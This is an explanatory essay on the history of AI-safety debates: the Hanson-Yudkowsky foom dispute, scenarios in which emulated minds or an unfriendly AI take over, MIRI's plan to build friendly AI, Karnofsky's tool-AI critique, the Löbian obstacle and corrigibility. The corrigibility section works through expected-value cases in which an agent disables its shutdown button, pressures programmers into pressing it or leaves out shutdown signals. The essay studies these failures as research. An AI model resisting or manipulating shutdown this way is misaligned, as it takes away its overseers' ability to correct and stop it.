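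A commentator on the economics site Econlib, writing about the collected debate, agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive in a gradual and decentralised way. But he was surprised that Hanson considered superintelligence plausible at all.

### Copied minds

Hanson thought brain emulations might arrive before anyone worked out how to write an AI. An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, made by scanning it in fine detail. Its makers would have to copy the brain accurately but would not need to understand how it thinks.

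In Hanson's scenario, dozens of groups start trying to build brain emulations once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. When one group eventually succeeds, the news brings huge investment to its rivals, so the leader is never much more than a year ahead. Its first emulations are expensive, and most of the savings come from many small improvements. It starts selling them before they are perfect because it can't resist the revenue, and customers take months or years to adapt. The whole economy then grows much faster, without anyone taking it over.

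Shulman thought even a short lead might be enough for a takeover. A government could scan a few loyal and capable experts, make millions of copies with the same aims, and test the copies for loyalty before trusting them. Working at enormous speed, the copies could improve themselves, build a decisive advantage and take control of the planet. Hanson said Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. He expected copies of the same person to quarrel, as twins do.

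Shulman replied that owners in Hanson's scenario would regularly switch off large groups of copies whose skills had gone out of date, and that the copies would expect this. He argued that the copies would revolt unless the owners had strong means of control, but that with such control somebody could use an obedient population of copies to take over the world. Hanson listed milder precautions, such as hardware for repossessing computers and hiring only copies with a peaceful record, and saw no reason why they should lead to world government.

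Shulman argued that one group might be able to take over with a lead of several months and millions of workers who never disagree, even without an AI that could rewrite itself in a few days. So rejecting a sudden intelligence explosion did not settle whether such a takeover was possible.

### Which evidence to trust

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about method. Hanson distrusted new theories invented to explain distant events. He wanted them tested first on familiar cases with plenty of data, as ideas from the study of economic growth had been. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted humans using ideas already tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers in that position might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction.

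Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If innovations that improve thinking matter most, he reasoned, writing and science should have caused the great accelerations. But few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. Yudkowsky replied that he was interested in how fast people made discoveries, not how fast populations or harvests grew. This protected his theory from Hanson's test but made it harder to check against the past.

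### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn the dispute into a question that economists could work on. When a mind spends its effort on improving minds, including its own, how much better do they get? He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. The effort could go into more computers, faster computers or better algorithms. He described three possible answers:

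- **Fizzle.** Each gain in performance takes exponentially more work than the last. An AI that puts an amount of work w into itself gets back log(w), and reinvesting that gives log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000, the first figure is about 6.908 and the second about 6.915, after which almost nothing changes. Even a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann might not be worth building.
- **Combustion.** The world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they learn, and it has grown roughly exponentially. AI gradually speeds this up, but one AI contributes little compared with seven billion people. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed the description.
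- **Explosion.** An AI can reinvest in its own mind, which people could never do, so it should improve much faster than human civilisation has. This was Yudkowsky's own view.

A simple model shows how much depends on the answer. It is an illustration and does not come from Yudkowsky's report. Let I be an AI's intelligence on some scale, starting at 1, and let it grow at the rate

dI/dt = c × I^k

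with c = 0.1 a year. Here k is an exponent, not the number of fissions in Fermi's pile. It determines how much faster the AI improves as it gets smarter. Doubling I speeds up improvement by about 41 percent if k is 0.5, doubles it if k is 1, and nearly triples it if k is 1.5.

| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
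| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Growth slows in percentage terms when k is below 1, is exponential when k is exactly 1, and reaches infinity in a finite time when k is above 1. Nothing real becomes infinite, so in the last case the model must fail before year 20. Yudkowsky accepted that physics limits intelligence, but if those limits are far above the human brain, growth would stop too late to ease worries about foom.

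Later authors have disagreed about which of these curves count as an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which needs k above 1. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom's version of the argument, also counts exponential growth. It then considers an AI that becomes harder to improve as it becomes more intelligent. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty eventually cancels the extra ability and growth is linear, as it would be with a k of 0.

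### Why the evidence did not settle k

Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. If better brains had become exponentially harder to evolve, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have been much slower than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take ten times as long. He added that people had made exponential progress with brains that hardly changed, so a mind that could also improve itself should do better.

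The evolutionary record is decent evidence against an early fizzle. But evolution redesigned brains at a fairly constant rate, and the brains did not redesign themselves. We therefore can't use the record to estimate k, which measures how much a smarter designer would gain from each improvement.

When Yudkowsky introduced the report on LessWrong, he said the growth of the human brain should count as evidence that extra brain tissue had become more useful to our ancestors, presumably because its wiring had improved. He said it did not directly show how intelligence increases with brain size.

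Hanson drew his evidence from economic history. Growth had been roughly exponential for long periods, which suggests a k near 1, and people usually find the easy gains first. He expected emulations to quickly become several orders of magnitude cheaper, after which further savings would be hard to find. But all of this evidence comes from a world where no worker could rewrite their own brain, so Yudkowsky could accept all of Hanson's figures and still argue that AI would change the rule that produced them.

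Intelligence also has no agreed unit, and the value of k depends on the unit. If intelligence (I) grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same AI has a k of 1 on one scale and 0 on the other. Data from the early years would not help much, because the three AIs in the model above are almost indistinguishable after five years, and any realistic measurement error would hide the difference. The value of k could also change over time, since an AI might improve easily for a while, get stuck, and then find a better approach.

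Yudkowsky did not claim to have measured the returns. He proposed that each side write down its curve and say which past observations would prove it wrong, and he hoped economists would take up the problem. Some later work used formal growth models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one in which AI software would improve faster and faster if returns exceeded a similar threshold, and finds the evidence inconclusive on whether they do.

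### What foom meant for strategy

In a sudden intelligence explosion, or "foom," the first system's goals would decide the outcome for everyone. Yudkowsky imagined an unfriendly AI that had just surpassed the rest of the world. It might get 10 units of whatever it valued by trading with humans, and 1,000 by taking everything, including the atoms in their bodies, so he expected it to take everything. He thought this followed from the technology, even if the AI's makers were peaceful.

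Hanson worried that talk like this could cause the disaster it described. Groups that believe they are in a total war stop sharing technology and tolerating dissent, and their rivals then have to do the same. He pointed out that people can describe any major invention as a war that somebody must win, and that governments have wasted a lot of money on technological races for this reason. He wanted an argument for treating AI differently.

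Yudkowsky said that whether one group could take over depended on the shape of technological progress. If progress was smooth, he argued, nobody could win everything, even by hoarding discoveries. If it was steep, a leader who hoarded discoveries could win but sharing them would prevent this, so people's expectations mattered, as Hanson had said. If progress had cliffs, a single discovery could give somebody the option of taking over, even if everyone had shared everything until then. He thought that progress in nanotechnology was probably steep and that progress in AI had cliffs.

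Foom would also leave no second chance, so the first AI's goals had to be almost exactly right. Yudkowsky thought only programmers who deeply understood intelligence could do this, by building an AI that verified each change to itself before making it. Those checks would slow the AI down. His nightmare scenario was that a less careful team would push a cruder program past the threshold without understanding it.

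There might not be a warning either, because a self-improving AI below the threshold would look much like EURISKO, a clever program that soon got stuck. Fermi knew when his nuclear pile would become self-sustaining because he understood neutrons, but in 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody understood thinking well enough to make a similar prediction about AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raises a related concern about AI companies: if self-improvement makes each new model a much bigger jump over the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AIs do.

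Hanson expected a more gradual transition, in which developers would have competitors, customers and regulators. (Paul Christiano later made his own case for a gradual takeoff.) Hanson advised anyone who feared that one competitor would dominate to support measures that keep competitors close together, such as shared standards and easy copying. Under Yudkowsky's assumptions this advice could be dangerous, because easy copying would also help careless teams, whose AI he expected to destroy the world.

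## 2010 to 2013: whether the institute should build the AI itself

If the first superintelligence will decide everyone's future, and a careless team might build it, a careful team has to build it first. Yudkowsky thought this team should be the Singularity Institute or something very like it. In a video that went online in 2011, he described his job as working out how to build a friendly AI and then building one. "Someone has to do it," he said. "'Someone' is us." Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) reopened the argument over whether this had been a good plan, and a commenter posted the video under the essay.

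### An openly stated aim

Yudkowsky had a practical reason for preferring a small project. He wrote in 2008 that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than achieving a global political change. The institute also expected a treaty restricting AI to be hard to enforce, because AI offered large benefits and a large advantage over competitors.

In 2011 he was still looking for people to join a friendly AI team. He was going to a conference at Google, hoping to make the connections he would need to assemble the team later, according to notes of a February conversation from Open Philanthropy (2011), a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In its strategic plan that year, the Singularity Institute saw an opportunity to hand its rationality training to another organisation and concentrate on friendly AI research.

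Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, was less committed than Yudkowsky to building the AI in-house. When the two rewrote the mission statement in early 2013, they compromised. MIRI, as the institute was now called, would try to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact. It would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build such an intelligence itself. Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would never need to build it, but he wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or "a functional equivalent", creating the AI.

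Yudkowsky did not soften his own language much. When a LessWrong reader asked in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013) what would count as success, he answered "actually constructing an FAI" (a friendly AI). He thought it would be very dangerous for MIRI to organise itself around anything less, because people who see their duty as lecturing others rarely confront the hardest problems. He added that he wouldn't consider his life wasted if somebody else picked up the work after MIRI ceased to exist.

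In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and two researchers who doubted MIRI's strategy, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic). In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky says that civilisation doesn't seem to be handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He did not think the work had to happen "in MIRI's basement", but he had never had much hope of approaching strangers who were about to finish a dangerous AI and giving them some results to make it safe. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the start, far more than any existing project did.

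Steinhardt disagreed with the last point. He thought the more technical work people did on safety in advance, the later in a project they could add safety. Amodei asked whether a friendly AI could include a vision system that Google had trained by ordinary statistical methods. Yudkowsky mostly accepted this, provided the learning algorithm was well understood and the module made no decisions about how the AI should act or change itself. He was much more pessimistic about trying to add a friendly design to a finished AI. The case for a special project depended heavily on this judgement, because if safety could be added late, MIRI could have published its results and let the big companies use them.

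### Karnofsky's objections

GiveWell had received repeated requests to evaluate the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to it. He had read most of the institute's publications and concluded that if its work affected the risk of extinction at all, it would increase that risk.

In his first objection, Karnofsky supposed that the institute had built a superintelligence, had an apparently airtight argument that the AI's goals were friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument. He still put the chance of a catastrophe above 90 percent if the institute then switched the AI on. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that under this plan the world's safety would depend on an untested theory.

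Karnofsky cited Wei Dai in support, who had compared the problem to cryptography. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove that a scheme is secure and then discover that the proof is wrong or that it used the wrong definition of security. Karnofsky thought the comparison understated the danger, since the programmers might also put their values into the AI correctly and find that those values lead to disaster.

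He also thought the whole scenario was too specific. Specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless, as if someone had tried to design Facebook before the internet existed. He gave more than 90 percent to the possibility that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would end up irrelevant or unimportant. (The 90 percent figures are Karnofsky's intuitions, and he said he had no tight argument for the first.)

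Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself, which had few impressive endorsements and published little. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, when its annual budget was $541,080. He saw no evidence that its staff were unusually rational, although they were about to spin off CFAR to train others in rationality. Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

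### Tool AI

In his remaining objection, Karnofsky proposed an alternative to an agent, which acts on its own conclusions. He called the alternative a tool, and Google Maps is an example. It plans routes much better than a person does, but it doesn't drive the car. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can ignore.

Agents and tools both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, as they can in most software, they can leave out the action. The resulting program would have no wishes, including any wish to deceive its users. People could use it to study how to build a friendly agent, and it might make all previous theory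 on the subject obsolete.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered that the English phrase "just make suggestions" specifies little about the program needed to do it. A Google Maps for every problem would have to understand what its user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without checking every possibility, and explain them. Nobody knew how to build any of these parts. He also doubted that a fixed copy of human planning methods would be enough. Computer scientists took about thirty years to write a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, so a machine that plans better than humanity must be able to do original research and write new code.

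He thought explanation was especially difficult. If you asked the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the accurate answer would be a tree of billions of positions. An AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could check that the protein would fold as predicted. So the programmers might require that people understand the plan, which would give the AI a reason to consider how its words affect them.

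Yudkowsky used a LessWrong commenter's example to illustrate what could follow. A patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies, accurately, that he will soon die of it. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

This example requires a program that chooses its report by what the report will make the reader do. Karnofsky's tool picks a plan and then describes it by a fixed procedure, so it doesn't choose the description for its effect on the reader. But a fixed procedure might describe a superhuman plan in a way that no human can follow. Yudkowsky's reply shows that a useful tool could be hard to build safely, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent. He accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but denied that the idea was so obvious that the institute had been negligent in not discussing it. He said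 the choice of design needed the same specialists he was trying to hire.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally takes the form of tools. Computers reallocate their memory without human approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone could approve the orders. People take humans out of the process when getting their advice is more trouble than it is worth. After the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, one LessWrong commenter thought that agency had turned out to be hard to keep out of capable systems, rather than something engineers had to add on purpose.

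### Philosophy's poor record

Wei Dai objected to the plan on different grounds in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013). He pointed out that the designers of a friendly AI would have to make many philosophical assumptions, such as what is good or how to make decisions, and that the AI might then fix those assumptions forever. Yet philosophers have almost never solved an important problem so completely that they agree on the answer.

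Carl Shulman had argued that a small team could adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design that it couldn't show to be safe. Wei Dai asked what the point was of aiming for a standard that the team would predictably fail to meet. He worried less that Yudkowsky would fail to solve the problems and waste his donors' money than that Yudkowsky would "solve them incorrectly" and think he had succeeded. Yudkowsky had often said that he had solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Wei Dai had read the solution and found it thoroughly unsatisfying.

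Yudkowsky expected the true answers to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusions. He didn't consider philosophers' failures much evidence about his own chances, because they worked so differently from him that they seemed like "entirely different sorts of creatures". He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who had independently reached the same view of free will. Yudkowsky would have been nervous if Drescher had spent decades on one of the remaining problems and failed.

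This defence is weak because anyone can shorten the list of relevant failures by deciding that the people who failed were not like them. A reader offered a better one, that philosophy looks hopeless partly because people rename its solved problems as science. Wei Dai replied that most of those problems had answers people could check by proof or experiment, and that this did not seem true of the problems in designing a friendly AI.

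Another participant, apparently Paul Christiano, doubted that anyone needed to solve these problems first. He suggested that designers could aim for an AI that leaves people in control, or one that pursues what people would want after thinking for longer. Wei Dai answered that people with simpler values or less patience would deploy each new system while careful developers were still working out how to control it. As a result, he argued, the careful developers would end up with a smaller and smaller share of the future.

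Shulman, then a MIRI research fellow, apparently wrote the reply in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* that questioned whether the world needed a small heroic team. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in under fifty years, 100 to 500 AIs of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times faster, could do it in less than a month. People could restrain such AIs, read their internal states and test copies of them. Much of the AI field would also work on the problem as the danger became visible. He still thought MIRI was worth funding, though he estimated that it had reduced the risk by less than 10 percentage points.

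Wei Dai worried that these AIs would be better at engineering than at philosophy, and would therefore speed up the development of dangerous AI more than they helped make AI safe. He also noted that humans could check very little of fifty years' work in a month.

### Smarter people first

Wei Dai had been recommending alternatives since 2004, when he suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying ways to make people more intelligent. By about 2011 he was proposing the use of cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as gifted as John von Neumann, some of whom could work on friendly AI when they grew up. Meanwhile, he proposed, everyone else should try to delay all significant AI projects.

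Human enhancement had been discussed before 2010. Vernor Vinge listed intelligence amplification as a route to the Singularity in 1993, and Shulman discussed repeated rounds of embryo selection in 2009. Yudkowsky considered putting human enhancement first and decided against it, though only mildly. Wei Dai suspects the idea faded because Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about building friendly AI directly, but he admits he has no direct evidence. Another commenter on his 2025 essay remembers people assuming that MIRI was already working on enhancement, which would also explain why few others took it up.

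A critic of that essay, apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, pointed out a serious weakness in the proposal. Most of today's geniuses don't work on friendly AI, and he thinks they have done more to advance the unfriendly kind. More geniuses might speed up everything and bring the same disaster sooner. They also wouldn't necessarily be in charge, since millions of people are already cleverer than the leaders who make the important decisions. So most of the benefit would have to come from the delay, and Wei Dai had not worked out how to make it last two decades.

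### The plan reconsidered

By 2025 MIRI had long given up on building a superintelligence, mainly because alignment had proved too hard. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai argues that the plan was bad given what people knew in 2013, and would have been bad even if alignment had been fairly easy.

He thinks a small team could never have been justifiably confident enough to switch the AI on, because some of the dangers would have been "illegible", meaning hard to notice or understand. So the plan was pointless if the team was cautious, since it would have done all the work and then not switched the AI on, and reckless if the team went ahead. The plan also relied on new and disputed philosophy. It would have given a few people the power to alter or destroy the world, and most of the world would have refused permission if asked.

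Most of these arguments were available at the time, though the word "illegible" was not. Karnofsky quoted the comparison with cryptography in 2012, and Wei Dai published the argument about philosophy in 2013. This supports his claim that nobody had to wait for the research to fail before doubting the plan.

Byrnes replied that a list of flaws proves little. As he understood it, the case for the plan had always been that it was very bad but "every other possible plan is even worse". In what seems to be another of his comments, he imagines an international AI project like CERN. That project would also have to choose a moral philosophy, and it would also miss hidden dangers, give somebody enormous power and risk the lives of people who hadn't agreed to it. He thinks someone will build superintelligence eventually, because it mainly requires ideas and people are already finding them.

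If he is right, the plan should be compared with other dangerous projects rather than with safety. But any government or AI company that thinks this way has the same reason to race. Another commenter said that nobody should build such an AI, but that it might be right to build it first if someone else was going to. Wei Dai objected that people tend to see themselves as careful and their rivals as reckless.

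Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, questioned whether building the AI had been MIRI's main plan. He had spent several hours a week with its researchers for roughly a decade, and had understood the strategy as making technical progress on alignment, creating a public field that could help, and improving the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. He also objected to Wei Dai's description of an AI that would "take over the world", and Wei Dai changed the phrase to "world-altering".

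Habryka's memories mostly cover the years after 2013. By then MIRI was moving towards a more limited AI that would perform a single pivotal act, an action big enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. The video and the October transcript are better evidence for the earlier period, and they show that Yudkowsky meant to build the AI or help a very similar group do it. After rereading the old discussions, Habryka was more convinced that there had been a real debate, in which people argued for "just going and building it" over human enhancement. He thought Yudkowsky had always admitted that the plan might fail.

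### Did the community speed up the race?

Wei Dai also claims that the plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. He cites two events, both taken from a single article. Shane Legg first came across the idea of artificial general intelligence in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Ten years later Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, after Yudkowsky had introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Wei Dai has been unable to find out why Yudkowsky made the introduction.

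Other evidence at least puts these people in the same circles. Karnofsky mentioned that Legg had commented on one of Yudkowsky's essays about friendly AI, and named Thiel as a prominent supporter of the institute. He doubted that Thiel shared its fears, because Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general. By 2012 Yudkowsky was listing Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, among the leading people working on general AI, with several million dollars of venture capital behind him.

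The community therefore quite plausibly helped DeepMind get started, but nobody in the discussion shows that Legg would otherwise have missed the idea or that DeepMind would have failed to find another investor. When the talk was given, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, so if the talk recruited Legg to the field, it served the institute's aim at the time.

None of this shows that the plan to build a friendly AI caused the race. Byrnes, who seems to have written the reply, separates the plan from the publicity around it, since Yudkowsky could have given talks and made introductions without trying to build anything. He would be surprised if Hassabis had started DeepMind to beat MIRI. He guesses that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail, and notes that DeepMind took a very different technical approach. He thinks there is a reasonable case that the publicity brought superintelligence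 closer, although it also helped create the field of alignment. Wei Dai's essay offers no evidence that the plan had this effect in OpenAI's case.

The distinction is awkward for Wei Dai, because in 2004 he had recommended, among other things, more publicity about the dangers of AI. Ambitious people who hear a warning that someone could soon build a machine powerful enough to take over the world also learn that such a machine may be possible.

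## 2013 to 2020: the mathematical research programme and its failure

A team that gets only one attempt at superintelligence can't learn from failure, so it needs another way to find out whether its design is right. MIRI turned to mathematics for this. By early 2013 it had handed over its rationality training and its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. It then cut back on outreach and concentrated on the mathematics of friendly AI.

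Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, later gave the fullest explanation of this choice in *2018 Update* (Soares 2018). He borrowed a comparison from Yudkowsky, who had imagined people trying to land on the Moon before anyone knew calculus or Newton's laws. They might build excellent rockets and still not know where to point them. Soares thought AI researchers were in a similar position, because words like "optimization" and "aiming" were too vague to support precise engineering.

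He called the remedy "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten he had been confused about infinity, and wondered what happens if you subtract it from both sides of an equation. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about it too, but later mathematicians sorted it out, and students can now learn the answer.

In 2014, MIRI published its first research agenda, on what it called agent foundations. The standard theory treats an agent like a chess player, who sits outside the board and can consider all of it. A real AI would be part of the world it reasons about, and much smaller than that world. It would also have to reason about itself, and its parts might work against each other. MIRI wanted a mathematical description of such an agent before anyone built one.

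### An agent that can't trust its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied an AI that builds improved versions of itself, each of which builds another. The aim was for the AI's goals to survive every step, like a pattern repeated across tiles.

Testing each new version would not be enough. If every change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, then after a million independent changes the chance that at least one has done so is about 63 percent. A mathematical proof doesn't accumulate risk in this way, because its conclusion is true if its axioms are. Yudkowsky thought something like proofs might suit changes to code on a computer chip, where events are highly predictable, though he did not expect them to make an AI absolutely safe.

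Now suppose that an agent, A, reasons in a formal system F, a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. A does something only after proving in F that it is safe. It wants to build a faster agent, B, which will use the same system and follow the same rule. A can't check all of B's actions in advance, since it is building B to find things A would not have thought of. It needs a general guarantee:

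*If F proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.*

A already behaves as though this were true, but in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a system like F can prove "if F proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. So A can get the guarantee for a particular action only if F already proves that action safe, in which case A didn't need B's judgement. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* give a short version of this derivation. MIRI's researchers called the problem the Löbian obstacle.

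Löb's short proof starts from the assumption that F proves □P → P, where □P means "F proves P". Gödel had shown how to construct sentences that refer to their own provability, so we can construct a sentence S equivalent to □S → P.

1. If F proves S, it also proves □S → P, because the two are equivalent. It can check its own proof of S, so it proves □S, and therefore P. F can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
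2. Combining this with □P → P, F proves □S → P.
3. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so F proves S, and therefore □S.
4. From □S and □S → P, F proves P.

If P is the statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that F is free of contradictions. A system that could prove that it is free of contradictions would also prove that 0 = 1, so a cleverer choice of axioms would not remove the obstacle.

A could still trust a successor that used a weaker formal system, since a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor's own successor would need a still weaker system, so each generation would be able to prove less than the last, which makes this a poor way for an AI to improve itself.

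Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for agents in simple, deterministic worlds. They had only a very crude version for agents that reason with probabilities, and they left open how such an agent should decide whether to modify itself. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, addressed the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent.

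Readers of the 2013 draft disagreed about whether this research mattered. One was relieved that MIRI was finally publishing technical work after seeming to spend its money on Harry Potter fan fiction. Another thought there might be 10 billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so research on one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. He pointed out that the Chinese economy also improves itself, and nobody expects a study of Chinese growth to help with AI safety. He suggested waiting until people had a better idea of what general AI would look like.

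Yudkowsky, who seems to have written the reply, said he would have found a paper on self-copying economies interesting too. He thought any precise model would do as a start, because its failures would show what to work on next. He compared the paper to a description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a working chess program like Deep Blue, he argued, but someone who can't give one doesn't understand the game. He conceded that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that the work brought anyone closer to a friendly AI.

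The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects that this difficulty is not limited to successors, because A can't prove that its own future conclusions will be true either. It compares the difficulty to the old philosophical problem of what justifies induction.

The objection about relevance has held up well. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would keep their goals. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic results of that kind. By then companies were building their most capable systems by training neural networks, which act without requiring a proof.

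### The off switch

In 2001 Yudkowsky had hoped that an AI would accept correction if it was unsure what friendliness meant. He and three co-authors concluded in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) that uncertainty wasn't enough. In their example, programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and assume they can complain if it does something alarming. The AI tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging them, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right thing to maximise.

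They also rejected adding a penalty for deception, because an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers would look for a way to influence them that the penalty's definition didn't cover. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

They wanted an agent that was corrigible, meaning it had no reason to resist correction. They studied the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. A good design would shut down when someone pressed the button, and would never try to prevent or cause a press. It would also make sure any machine it built obeyed the button. Otherwise, it would do its job.

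Suppose the agent values normal operation at 10 and shutdown at 0, and there is a 50 percent chance that the programmers will press the button. If it leaves the button alone, it expects

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If it keeps the button from being pressed, it gets 10. It would therefore accept any loss smaller than 5 to disable the button or talk the programmers out of pressing it.

Making shutdown more attractive creates the opposite problem. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent expects 15 if it leaves the button alone and 20 if it gets somebody to press it. An agent that can't reach the button might do something frightening to make the programmers press it.

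The agent has no reason to interfere only when both outcomes are worth the same. Armstrong had suggested a way to arrange this, called utility indifference. If the programmers press the button, the agent receives compensation equal to

(expected value of normal operation if nobody presses) − (expected value of shutdown if somebody does).

In the example the compensation is 10 − 0 = 10, so the agent gets 10 either way and won't give up anything to change the odds. The designers' formula recalculates the compensation for every first action the agent could take, so the two outcomes stay equal as circumstances change.

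Unfortunately, this agent won't pay anything to keep the button working either. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the shutdown signal would take a little extra time, which lowers the value of normal operation from 10 to 9.9. If it leaves the signal out, the machines will carry on after a shutdown, which the designers have rated at −1,000. (The figures are only for illustration.)

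| | Machines obey the signal | Machines ignore the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 9.9 | 10 |
| Shutdown before compensation | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 9.9 | 1,010 |
| Shutdown after compensation | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent leaves the signal out to save a tenth of a point. However bad the designers make a failed shutdown, the compensation grows to match. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a forum post that explains the paper, gives the example of an AI that coordinates drones and would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make sure they landed safely after a shutdown.

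This was a serious failure, since *Utility indifference*, a page on Arbital, a reference site that hosted many of MIRI's ideas, lists preserving the switch among the method's goals. It is also hard to repair, because the designers wanted the agent to pursue its normal goal exactly as if the switch didn't exist until someone pressed it, and an agent with only that goal has no reason to preserve the switch.

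Soares and colleagues also found a stranger problem, in which the compensation formula gives an agent a reason to have its button pressed after bad news. Suppose normal operation will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the toss expects 5. If it instead builds a mechanical arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, when normal operation is worth 10. The formula therefore makes a press worth 10 too. The agent now expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, although it hasn't affected the toss. An agent that couldn't build the arm might resolve to do damage after any bad news, so that people would press the button for it.

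The paper suggested that a different way of calculating "what would have happened" might fix the coin problem, but it offered no similar hope for the building site. It also left open how to define shutdown. An AI halfway through putting up a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped every crane at once, while taking the building down safely could keep it running for days. The researchers never meant to fit a real AI with this kind of button. They could not solve this small, clear case, which they had chosen as an example of a larger problem.

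The results follow from ordinary expected-value reasoning, as the *Pedagogical Guide* points out, so they don't depend on strange assumptions about AI. But they do assume an agent that maximises expected value, so they don't establish whether a system trained in some other way would resist shutdown. The *Guide* also suggested that a solution might require abandoning expected-value maximisers.

### Probabilities for mathematics

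MIRI's most celebrated theoretical result, from 2016, concerned how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that one hasn't yet worked out. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth decimal digit of pi would sensibly give a 10 percent chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory requires the probability to be 1 or 0, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real AI would have limited time to think, and would constantly face questions whose answers it hadn't yet calculated.

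Scott Garrabrant, Andrew Critch, Soares and two other researchers proposed a solution called logical induction, which treats probabilities as market prices. A share pays $1 if a mathematical statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 percent. Every day a theorem-proving program settles a few more statements, and a growing number of simple programs trade the shares. In the long run these programs include every trading strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. The algorithm sets prices so that no strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

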